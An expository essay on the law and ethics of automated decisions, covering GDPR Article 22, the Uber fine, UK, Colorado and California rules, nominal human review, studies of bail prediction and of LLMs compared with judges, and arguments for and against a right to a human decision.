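Suppose, then, that the 0.58 came from an agency and that the bank's officer nearly always refuses people with such scores. The agency has made an automated decision about the applicant, and the officer's presence at the bank does not help it. The agency needs an exception of its own. It has no contract with the applicant, so it will probably have to look to consent or to national legislation. (The Court left it to the German judges to decide whether Germany's law on scoring was good enough.)

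It is less clear how far this applies to a bank that calculates its own scores. The fourth step is much weaker there, because the bank both calculates the score and refuses the loan, and holds all the information. One could still argue from the first three steps that an in-house score is a decision whenever the officer draws strongly on it. Whether it counts as one matters most when the officer weighs the file properly and usually agrees with the model.

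It is also hard to measure how strongly a decision draws on a score. Two officers might each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants below the threshold, when without the score the first would have refused 93 of them and the second 60. The score influences the second officer far more, but their records look identical. To tell them apart, the bank would have to find out what each would have done without the score, for instance by hiding it in a random sample of cases, as the researchers did with the judge in Dane County.

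### The fine on Uber

The largest test of Article 22 so far concerns Uber's suspension of drivers' accounts. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice dated 8 October 2026 from the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, summarises the case. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customers' reviews were too low. If the reviews stayed low, it closed the account permanently. Drivers lost their income from Uber for as long as they were locked out.

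The complaint came from 171 French drivers, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch regulator handled the case instead of the French one. It found that Uber had violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. According to the EDPB, Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

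The decisions about low ratings closely resemble the loan decision, because in both a number falls below a line and someone loses access to something important. Customers supply the ratings, but a passenger who gives two stars for a late pickup is not deciding whether the driver may go on working, just as the clerk who types in an applicant's salary is not deciding whether he gets the loan. Under Article 22, human involvement means taking part in the decision, and supplying data for it does not count.

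An earlier Dutch case against Uber concerned nominal human review. Several drivers dismissed for alleged fraud sued in Amsterdam, and Uber replied that a team of employees had looked into their cases. The district court accepted this in 2021. In 2023 the appeal court reversed that ruling for most of the drivers, because Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. A company that relies on human involvement has to be able to prove more than the existence of a review team.

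### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening these rules in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's data laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), an early draft from the member states' side, includes the Commission's wording for Article 22. That wording would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies.

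This makes little logical difference, because "not unless an exception applies" and "only where an exception applies" permit the same decisions. The wording could still matter in court, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and may read conditions on a permission less strictly.

A few words in the contract exception would have a larger effect. Automation could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". For the small lender with three applicants a day, the fact that an officer could easily decide those cases currently counts heavily against automating them. Under the proposal, it would no longer count. "Necessary" would keep some meaning, since under the proposed preamble a company with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the least intrusive. But the lender would compare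 automated options only with each other, not with a decision by the officer.

The member states have gone back and forth on this. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a first draft that seemed to have dropped the change to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). But the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April from the Council presidency, presents a new compromise that keeps "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and adds to the preamble that a contract can justify automation even if a human could have decided. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May restores the words "right not to be subject". So by the spring the governments were willing to keep the form of Article 22 but concede much of what the Commission wanted from it.

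On 21 October 2026 the member states' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position for the whole package. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the European Parliament must also adopt a position before negotiations can begin, that it had not yet done so, and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In March, national leaders had called for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, a deadline that now looks very hard to meet. For now, Article 22 applies unchanged.

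### Permission with safeguards in the United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and has since replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed most significant automated decisions, as long as the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, describes this as a shift away from prohibition that lets organisations automate in more circumstances.

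A British bank may now refuse the applicant automatically at 0.58 without showing that automation is necessary or that he consented. Article 22B keeps two restrictions. The first applies to decisions based on sensitive information, such as data about health or religion. If the bank's model used payments to a cancer clinic, the bank would need either the applicant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision would also have to be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. The second restriction bars automated decisions where the organisation's legal basis for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance.

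Article 22A also puts into the statute what the EU had left to guidelines. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO lists what it expects of the human:

- She reviews the decision at a point where her review can affect the outcome.
- She is able to influence the outcome.
- She has the discretion and authority to alter it.
- Her training lets her understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
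- She takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A person has to review every decision. A bank that checks one refusal in 20 has made the other 19 automatically. The people who designed the system do not count as reviewers, because they finished their work long before the applicant applied. Someone who only enters the data does not count either. The ICO also advises organisations to record how the person took part. Its guidance is still a draft, so it shows how the ICO is likely to interpret the statute, and a court could interpret it differently.

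Meaningful human involvement can be harder to show than one of the ICO's examples suggests. In the example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late too often, and a manager looks at the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. The manager can check whether the employee was late and allow for reasons such as a train strike. The loan officer's score of 0.58, however, is a prediction, and she can't tell from the file whether it is right. Under Article 22A, anyone assessing human involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. This matters, according to the ICO, because reviewers often find profiling hard to explain or challenge. Credit models are a common form of profiling, so the loan officer will need to do more than the manager to show that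 her involvement was meaningful.

Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular arrangements do or do not involve a human meaningfully. Such regulations could give banks certainty, but they could also let a government make a weak form of review lawful without changing what the reviewer does.

### Colorado's test of influence

A Colorado act whose duties begin on 1 January 2027 applies whenever a deployer uses a system's output to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

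A loan officer who sees a score of 0.58, thinks hard and refuses the loan is therefore covered by the Colorado act but not by Article 22. The same is true if the officer approves the loan, though the bank then has fewer duties to the applicant. In either case, the bank must give notice that it uses such a system, which it can do through a prominent public posting. If it refuses the loan, it must also send the applicant, within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it, with instructions for finding out more. It must explain the applicant's rights to correct errors and ask for human review. The bank must keep records for three years. A lender that already sends the refusal notices required under federal credit law need not send a second one if the federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements.

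The definition does not make clear whether a score "affects the outcome" when the officer would have refused the applicant without it. In the ordinary sense it does not, because the outcome would have been the same. But the list of examples suggests that a score need only change how the officer reaches her decision. This broader reading is much easier to apply, since nobody can rerun the officer's decision without the score. It also fits the purpose of the notice, which is to tell people what part a system played. The state attorney general's rules may settle the question, which is also part of the dispute with the Chamber of Commerce over when to presume influence.

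A test of influence also has gaps. The act excludes tools that summarise a file without drawing inferences about the person, which made sense when such tools only sorted documents. A language model that condenses a 40-page credit file to one page must choose what to include. If it opens with two missed payments from 2023 and omits the hospital stay that explains them, the officer may refuse as readily as if she had seen a low score. Because the summary only selects true facts and contains no inference about the applicant, it is legally unclear whether the act covers it. A tool like Nevada's, which drafts a ruling and recommends an outcome, is an easier case because the act's list includes recommendations.

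Broad coverage also has a drawback. Almost every lender uses a credit score, so almost every borrower in Colorado will see the notice, and people soon stop reading notices that appear everywhere. The description that follows a refusal should be more useful, because it has to cover what the system did in that decision.

### California's two approaches

California's privacy regulator began close to Colorado's position and ended up close to Europe's. Its 2024 draft regulations covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for instance by producing a score that a person uses as a key factor. The regulator removed this provision after businesses objected. The final regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

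Under these regulations, human involvement requires a person to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. These requirements are close to the British regulator's list, but they are part of a binding definition. If the officer meets all three, the bank is outside the rules on automated decisions. Otherwise, the bank must give notice before using the system, answer requests for information about it and, subject to exceptions, let people opt out.

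California's privacy statute also exempts personal information that financial institutions handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers most of what a bank learns from someone applying for a personal loan. The regulations list lending as a significant decision, but they would probably not cover an ordinary bank's refusal at a score of 0.58. An employer that used the same kind of score to reject job applicants would not have this exemption.

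Senate Bill 7, which California's legislators passed in 2025, distinguished two levels of reliance on automated systems in discipline and dismissal. It would have forbidden employers to rely solely on a system when disciplining or dismissing a worker. An employer that relied *primarily* on a system's output would have had to appoint a human reviewer to gather and examine other evidence, such as personnel files or the worker's own work. This second rule addressed a case that Article 22 handles badly, in which a human plays a real but small part in the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its restrictions were too broad. Legislators took up discipline and dismissal again in 2026 with Senate Bill 947.

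The table shows how the tests apply to the loan, assuming that the bank built its own model and setting aside California's exemption for financial data.

| What happens at 0.58 | EU | UK | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer weighs the file and is free to lend | Normally outside Article 22 | Outside the rules on automated decisions | Inside the act | Outside the rules on automated decisions |
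| The officer signs the refusal without reading the file | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Lawful with safeguards | Inside the act | Lawful with notice and, usually, an opt-out |
| The software refuses on its own | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Lawful with safeguards | Inside the act | Lawful with notice and, usually, an opt-out |

### What a nominal reviewer is worth

Formally, an officer who signs without reading gives the bank no advantage, since the second and third rows are the same. She may still help the bank a good deal in practice, because to outsiders she looks like the officer in the first row.

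Suppose the bank's model recommends refusing 10,000 applicants a year. An officer would need about 3,330 hours to spend 20 minutes on each file, or about 42 hours to spend 15 seconds on each. The bank could instead automate the refusals openly and offer a human review to anyone who asks. If 5 percent of the applicants ask and each review takes half an hour, the reviews would take 250 hours.

Under Article 22, a bank that cannot rely on an exception has only one lawful option, which is to use the officer who spends 20 minutes. Pretending to use her saves about 3,290 hours a year. In the UK, the bank can lawfully automate the decision openly, which takes little staff time, so pretending saves only about 210 hours. The British reform therefore weakens the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, but it does so by no longer requiring a real one. An EU bank that can use the contract exception faces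 much the same choice as a British bank, and the Commission's amendment would put more banks in that position.

Colorado tests how much a score influenced the decision, so a bank owes the same notices with or without a human reviewer. A major advantage of this test is that a bank gains no legal benefit from spending 42 hours of a nominal reviewer's time. The drawback is that a conscientious officer brings no legal benefit either, so the bank needs another reason to employ one, such as better decisions. Deployers instead have an incentive to argue that a score was only a minor factor, or to replace the score with a summary.

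The SCHUFA judgment gives credit agencies a strong reason to make lenders promise in writing that they also consider information other than the score. An agency's legal position depends on whether lenders draw strongly on its scores, but the agency cannot see how they make their decisions. Some lenders who make this promise will keep it, and others will add a second factor that almost never changes the result.

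Companies' own accounts of their systems are poor evidence of how common nominal review is. The ICO reports that only 1 percent of British businesses surveyed in 2024 said they used automated decision-making, and that many organisations call their systems "decision support". It infers that true automation is rare because many systems retain some human involvement. That may be right, but a company with a legal reason to call its system decision support will tend to do so whatever the human does. In another survey the ICO cites, 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67 percent said they check them significantly, but these figures don't show how often the checkers change anything.

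At 50 euros an hour, the 3,290 hours saved each year are worth about 165,000 euros, much less than a regulator can fine a large bank. But the regulator first has to find out that the review is nominal. The Uber investigation began because drivers suspected that software had locked them out and 171 of them complained. An applicant who receives a refusal with an officer's name at the bottom doesn't suspect this, and so is less likely to complain. To detect nominal review, a regulator has to ask for more than a record that a human took part. It could start with the times at which the officer opened and closed each file, since reviewing 10,000 loan applications in 42 hours leaves about 15 seconds for each, too little time to read one.

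## Decision authority: the case for letting a machine decide

Laws like Article 22 consider whether a human took part in a decision, regardless of whether the human improved it. Suppose a bank's model predicts repayment more accurately than its loan officers do. The conclusion that the bank should therefore let the model approve and refuse loans by itself combines three claims: that the model can produce better outcomes, that the bank may delegate the decision to it, and that the applicant has reason to accept the result.

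Any of these can be true without the others. A retired banker may judge borrowers better than anyone at the local bank, but nobody has given him the power to refuse them a loan. A school may fill its last places by lottery, though drawing lots involves no skill at picking pupils. A bank may be legally free to refuse an applicant who has no reason to think the refusal correct.

### Bail in New York

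The best-known evidence that a machine can outperform judges comes from bail decisions, where a judge must predict what a defendant will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on hundreds of thousands of New York City cases and simulated using its predictions to decide whom to release. The city could have cut crime, which here mainly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. The judges had released about half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released then missed court.

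As in Dane County, nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if free. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) calls this the selective labels problem. The judge may also have had a good reason that the record omits, such as a threat the defendant made in the courtroom.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by comparing judges who hear similar cases but differ in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of them miss court. A stricter judge with a comparable caseload releases 800, and 70 miss court. The researchers take the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and let the model choose 100 of them to jail. If 45 of those 100 had missed court, the model's 800 releases include 45 people who missed court, compared with the stricter judge's 70. Every outcome in this calculation is known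 because the model jails only people whom the lenient judge released.

The method cannot show what would happen if the model released people whom every judge would jail. The researchers had to assume that these defendants, if released, would behave much like released defendants with similar records. The results also came from a simulation, and a real court might have applied the model differently.

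A good result for one model does not mean that another will do well. The much simpler tool in Dane County would have done worse than the judge.

### Choosing what to predict

The New York judges may have had different goals from the model's. Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Judge AI* that New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, but many also weighed the seriousness of the crime and public safety. A model optimized for one goal will usually outperform people pursuing three if only that goal is measured.

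Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked other outcomes. They found that a model could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. So the judges' other goals probably do not explain the whole gap.

Someone still has to choose the goal, and also how much of one harm to accept in order to avoid another. Let *J* be the harm of jailing a defendant before trial, *M* the harm of a missed court date, and *p* the probability that the defendant will miss court. Releasing him has an expected harm of *pM*, so jailing him does less harm only if

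*p* > *J* / *M*

Someone who thinks a missed court date is twice as bad as a spell in jail will jail defendants whose risk of missing one is above 50 percent, while someone who thinks it is ten times as bad will set the threshold at 10 percent. Data about defendants can't settle which of them is right. The two main results from New York, less crime or fewer people in jail, are likewise two ways of using the same gain in accuracy, and the model can't determine which is better.

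The choice of training data can hide a value judgment too. According to *Judging facts, judging norms*, courts use models that predict a fact, such as whether someone will reoffend, to judge what should happen to that person. The paper shows that a model trained on people's answers to factual questions can produce different judgments from one trained on their answers about whether someone broke a rule.

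Defenders of automation reply that judges make all these choices too, without stating them and each in their own way. A programmer has to write the goal down, so people can argue about it. This is an advantage only if the person who writes it has the authority to make the choice. If the statute doesn't specify how to weigh jail against missed hearings, a contractor who thinks of the ratio as a technical setting may end up choosing it.

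### Language models and federal judges

Judges also interpret the law, which the bail model did not do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. The materials varied in whether precedent supported the conviction or went against it, and in whether the defendant was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court. The experiment's designers considered the defendant's attitude legally irrelevant.

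GPT-4o tended to follow the precedent and showed no significant sign of sympathy. The judges did roughly the opposite. When the precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40 percent of the judges did. Three of the judges also reversed the conviction after giving reasons that pointed towards upholding it, a slip that GPT-4o never made. (The judges had an hour, which can't have helped.)

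Posner and Saran nonetheless doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge, because it decided much as the students did and hardly anyone thinks students are better judges than professionals. But a student may be worse than a professional at finding facts, running a hearing and knowing when a rule has gone wrong, and still follow precedent more faithfully. The experiment could only show who was better at the part of judging it tested. Even on that part, a judge who rejected the precedent had not necessarily made a mistake, because the precedent was persuasive and not binding.

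A follow-up experiment used a much more ordinary dispute. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court puts her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 when researchers first ran the experiment, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies. In some versions the judge sits in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In others the judge sits in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took that to mean the state where both friends lived.

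In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) report that GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges had given it 52 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, but the older models GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each scored 50 percent.

How bad the judges' 52 percent is depends on what counts as an error. Posner and Saran think that South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgment, so a judge who chose the law of the accident site under that standard may not have made an error. Wyoming's rule leaves no room for judgment. The reported results imply that judges followed the Wyoming rule about 77 percent of the time and the South Dakota standard about 45 percent, if each version of the case counts equally. These figures are rough because only 61 judges were spread over eight versions. But even if every South Dakota answer was legitimate, the judges misapplied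 a simple rule in nearly a quarter of the Wyoming cases, while GPT-5 applied it correctly every time.

Those judges applied the cap in 31 percent of cases, though the law called for it in 46 percent, which suggests that some may have deliberately departed from the law so that a badly injured woman would get full compensation. The experiment doesn't show whether judges should do this. People who think that legislatures should settle such matters will prefer GPT-5, while those who think that judges keep the law tolerable by bending it when it produces an injustice will see its perfect score as a warning.

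It does show that a language model can apply a clear legal rule to a tidy set of facts more reliably than judges working under time pressure. Real cases involve disputed facts and witnesses who may be lying, which neither experiment tested.

### Delegation under existing law

A government agency with an accurate system still needs legal permission to let it decide. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that American agencies mostly have that permission already. Agencies must give reasons for their decisions, and nobody can fully trace how a machine-learning model reached a particular result, but Coglianese points out that courts have never required exhaustive reasons. For example, an agency that fines a company for storing food too warm must show that its thermometer is accurate, but it doesn't have to explain how thermometers work.

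On this view, a benefits agency could justify an automated refusal by describing the system's goal and data and showing that it meets the goal at least as well as the staff did. Judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions. The constitutional test for fair procedure also seems to favour such a system. The test weighs the importance of the person's interest, the chance of reducing mistakes and the cost to the government. An accurate, cheap system does well on the last two.

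One weakness of the comparison with a thermometer is that anyone can check a thermometer against another one, but no instrument measures whether a person is too disabled to work. The usual benchmark is what human officials decided, and Coglianese cites a study of one Social Security office where judges' rates of granting benefits ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. That range is a powerful argument against leaving things as they are, but it also makes a replacement hard to validate, since a model that matched those judges on average might only have averaged their mistakes. Coglianese suggests running the system alongside officials on randomly chosen cases and having expert panels examine the disagreements, which would help a good deal if the experts agree with each other.

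Since Coglianese wrote, the US Supreme Court has also ended judges' deference to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes, in *Loper Bright* (2024). Agencies can still expect some deference on technical findings. But if an agency builds a debatable reading of "disabled" into its model's target, a court will now decide for itself whether that reading is right.

Lobel (2024) goes further in *Automation Rights*, arguing that the law should sometimes require automation. She objects that legislators count an AI system's failures without asking how often people fail at the same task. She wants them to compare people and AI systems on performance, opacity, liability, prospects for improvement, how many people each can serve and how easily others can trace failures. Where the machine does better, requiring a human to have the last word can make results worse, as the earlier example of a reviewer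 and a very accurate machine showed.

Aviation already has a rule of the kind Lobel wants. At certain altitudes, aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they are on autopilot, so pilots have to give up the controls where a mistake would be most dangerous. But everyone agrees that planes should not collide and can tell whether they did, while consequential decisions seldom have a goal so widely shared or a result so easy to check. Humans may also decide better than the machine. Lobel writes that the evidence shows tools such as COMPAS reducing racial bias overall, but that general claim is little help to a court comparing its own tool with its own judges. A duty to automate would need local evidence and would have to lapse when that evidence changed.

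A decision-maker must also have the power to delegate. A legislature can authorise an agency to automate, but someone chosen by the parties to decide their case can't simply pass the decision on. In April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) argues that the arbitrator was at fault because he delegated the core of his job, which would have been wrong even if the citations had been real. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), emphasises the fictitious sources more and notes that the court said an award may stand if AI played only a minor part. On either reading, the arbitrator had no permission to let the tool decide.

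### Participation and rule by algorithm

Permission from a court or legislature may not satisfy people who think citizens should participate in public decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that a legitimate decision procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, as well as produce good results. Many of us would object to rule by a small group of wise experts, even if their policies were excellent, because we would be shut out. Danaher thinks algorithms pose the same threat, perhaps in a worse form, because even the experts may not understand their reasoning. He doubts that society can resist algorithms altogether, or that transparency or expert review will restore much participation.

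Coglianese answers that people take part earlier. Legislators set the system's goal, and officials who answer to the public design and audit it. Once the system is running, career ambition and bribes don't influence it, so it may carry out the legislature's wishes more faithfully than thousands of officials would.

This is a good answer for routine administration under a clear statute, but it is much weaker where the statute is vague, because then the officials who set *J* and *M* are making policy and few citizens will know. It also deals only with the public as a whole. A claimant at a hearing takes part in her own case by answering questions and telling the official what the file leaves out, and voting for the legislature does not replace that. Coglianese accepts part of this point and proposes that courts recognise a right to human empathy, so that someone listens to the claimant even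 if a machine decides.

Danaher's objection is weaker when applied to banks. Loan applicants have never had much say in how banks choose their customers, so they have little say to lose when software makes the choice.

### One error in many places

Two systems can make the same number of mistakes and do very different amounts of harm. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary refusal by one firm is not usually a serious moral wrong, because the person can go elsewhere. They argue that it becomes a serious wrong when many firms rely on the same algorithm, or on similar algorithms trained on the same data, and the person is refused everywhere.

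Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 100 of them. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, about one person is refused by all three (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the lenders all use the same model, the same 100 people are refused by all three. Each lender's accuracy is 90 percent in both cases, so testing any one lender would not reveal the difference.

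GPT-4.1's results in the car accident experiment show how uniform such errors can be. It followed South Dakota's standard every time and never followed Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where the friends lived. A litigant assigned one of 61 confused judges has some chance of a correct ruling, but nobody with such a case would have that chance if every court in Wyoming used GPT-4.1.

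One advantage of a shared error is that fixing it once fixes it everywhere, whereas no single update could have corrected all the judges who made mistakes. But somebody has to notice the error first, which is harder when every lender reaches the same answer. Human lenders can also share their errors, as when American banks refused for decades to lend in Black neighbourhoods, so a machine should be compared with the lenders a town actually has.

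Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness, so that different firms refuse different people. This need not cost much near the threshold, since in the earlier figures a loan to someone with a score of 0.58 costs the bank only 5 on average. If every lender approved a random share of applicants just below its threshold, few of those applicants would be refused everywhere.

### When a person has reason to accept the result

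In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when one person should defer to another's decision. According to his normal justification thesis, someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by working things out yourself. Raz gave the example of two people who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. She should base her decision on the reasons that apply to them, such as what their contract says. Once she has ruled, they should stop weighing those reasons for themselves and do as she says. If each still acted on his own view of the contract, there would have been no point in asking her.

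This comparison doesn't require the authority to be human. Raz did think that a directive must at least be presented as someone's view of what people should do. A score of 0.58 isn't presented as a view, but a ruling drafted by a language model reads like one, and an institution can adopt a system's output as its own. So a system could probably pass Raz's test, at least as an institution's instrument.

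It is harder to say whom the model would have authority over. The loan officer's job gives her a reason to lend to people who will repay. On Raz's account, if she would do this better by following the model than by trusting her own judgment, she should follow it and stop reweighing the debts and income it already includes. She may still act on the applicant's new job, which was not in the model's data. Authority of this kind also varies from person to person, so the bail judges who did better than the algorithm would have no reason to defer to it.

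The refusal, however, doesn't help the applicant act on his own reasons, because it serves the bank's. He may have to put up with it, since a bank may choose its borrowers within the law, but that would be equally true if the bank's model were mediocre. Raz's thesis therefore supports the machine's authority over the bank's staff much better than its authority over customers.

Raz's argument for authority fits some decisions better than others. Two businesses that disagree about a bill both have reason to want the sum their contract requires. If a system finds that sum more reliably than they could, each has reason to accept its answer, including the one that has to pay. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. Many choices between medical treatments plausibly fall under this exception too, however accurate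 the machine is.

The people affected also need some way of knowing that the system is good, and their satisfaction is weak evidence that it is. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese reports that customers who have used eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. That suggests people can be content with a machine's ruling when the stakes are low, but it doesn't show that the rulings are right.

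### Judging an AI judge by its opinions

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed a more direct test in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). An AI system and human judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of legal experts evaluates them without knowing who wrote which. Volokh argues that if the system's opinions are at least as persuasive as the average judge's, we should be willing to let it judge. In his view, how the system produces its opinions doesn't matter, because we can't see inside a human judge's head either, and we rely on her written opinion to assess whether she decided well.

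GPT-5 might do well on such a test. Posner and Saran read its opinions in the car accident case and found all of them clear, accurate and well written. But an opinion can persuade without revealing what produced the decision. Volokh could reply that disqualifying a machine for this reason would also disqualify many human judges. In Posner and Saran's war crimes study, none of the human judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons, even though it seems to have influenced them.

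A bigger difficulty is that a skilled writer can often make a persuasive case for either side. If the same system writes one opinion for the plaintiff and another for the defendant, and the experts find both convincing, they have learned that the system writes well but not which side should win. Researchers could check for this by including such pairs in the test. They could also change a legally irrelevant fact and see whether the result changes, as in the sympathy experiments.

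Volokh's test also depends on persuading legal experts, and the person who loses may remain unpersuaded, as in human courts. But the test at least requires the system to produce an argument that the loser's lawyer can attack, which a credit score alone does not provide.

### Who signs an AI arbitrator's award

The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution, launched what it calls an AI arbitrator in November 2025. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure. Both parties must agree to use the system. They submit their documents and check that it has summarised their claims correctly. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. Despite the system's name, this procedure is closer to the one for Nevada's unemployment appeals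 than to one in which a machine has decision authority.

The human arbitrator also signs the award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator*, so this is formally decision assistance. The association stresses that every award belongs to the human arbitrator, who is responsible for catching the system's mistakes.

The association began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, which suit a machine because nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying. It trained the system on its own past construction awards, and early tests suggested that cases would finish 20 to 25 percent sooner and cost at least 35 percent less. But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026. This is presumably partly because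 both sides must agree to use it, and a party that expects to lose or wants to delay has little reason to choose a faster procedure.

This arrangement is much easier to justify than the one in Quebec, where the arbitrator had let a tool do his reasoning, because here the parties know that a system will write the first draft and have asked for it. Some legislators still want limits. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes California as moving towards becoming the first state to prohibit arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Such a ban might not cover the association's system, because a human makes the final decision, at least formally.

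The parties cannot easily tell whether the human does so in practice. They can correct the summary of their own claims, but they never see the draft award. They receive the same kind of signed document whether the arbitrator rewrites half the draft or signs it unread. The association could settle the matter by publishing how often its arbitrators change the system's proposed outcome.

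## The right to a human decision: arguments and replies

Suppose a benefits agency replaces its officials with a system that makes fewer mistakes than they did. The system refuses a woman's claim, and she objects only that a person should have decided it. Showing that the system is accurate doesn't answer her objection, because she is asserting a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known attempt to write such a right into law.

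### What the right would guarantee

The strongest form of the right requires a human to decide the case before the outcome takes effect. A weaker form lets the machine decide first and allows anyone who loses to appeal to a human. The right could also apply only on request, so that people who want a human to decide can opt out of a machine decision in advance.

*The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) describes an appeal of this kind that England's online service for money claims already offers. When a defendant admits a debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a party who dislikes them can ask a judge to reconsider. The White House preferred an opt-out in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which said that people should be able to choose a human alternative "where appropriate" (quoted in The Regulatory Review).

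None of these can mean only that a human had some part in the decision, because engineers choose every system's goal, data and design. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq therefore interprets the right as requiring human judgment after the system has classified the person. Anyone who defends this right has to explain why an engineer's earlier care is not enough and human judgment must come after the classification.

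A right to a human decision must also hold in some cases where it makes the results worse. Otherwise it is only advice to use humans where they do better. If the right belongs to the person the decision is about, she can normally waive it, as two companies do when they agree to let a machine settle their dispute. Some of the arguments for a human decision would forbid even that agreement.

### Dignity

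The philosopher Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, is concerned with people who already owe each other something because of their roles, such as a judge and a defendant, a doctor and a patient, or fellow citizens. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Judges and doctors have duties to the particular people whose cases they handle.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, those duties include recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents.
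3. To show this respect, someone has to grasp what the decision means for this person's life, endorse it and bear its moral weight.
4. An AI system cannot do that, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.
5. A judge or doctor who hands over the decision therefore fails the person, even if the system decides exactly as an expert would have.

Susienka thinks that people who hand over hard decisions also lose the capacity to make them and the sense that they are responsible for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself may begin to doubt the law that requires it, and a society needs people in a position to have such doubts.

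The third premise requires more than a kind messenger, since a doctor who reads out a system's verdict has not endorsed it. But it may not require a human to make the decision. Suppose an oncologist knows that a model chooses treatments better than she does. She follows its recommendation after making sure that it fits what the patient wants from the time he has left, explains it to him, and is there when the treatment fails. She seems to bear the weight of the decision, although the model picked the treatment. If so, the argument rules out leaving the patient to the machine but permits decision assistance, however strongly the doctor relies on the advice. Susienka is wary of this compromise because she doubts that people who can override a system would do so often.

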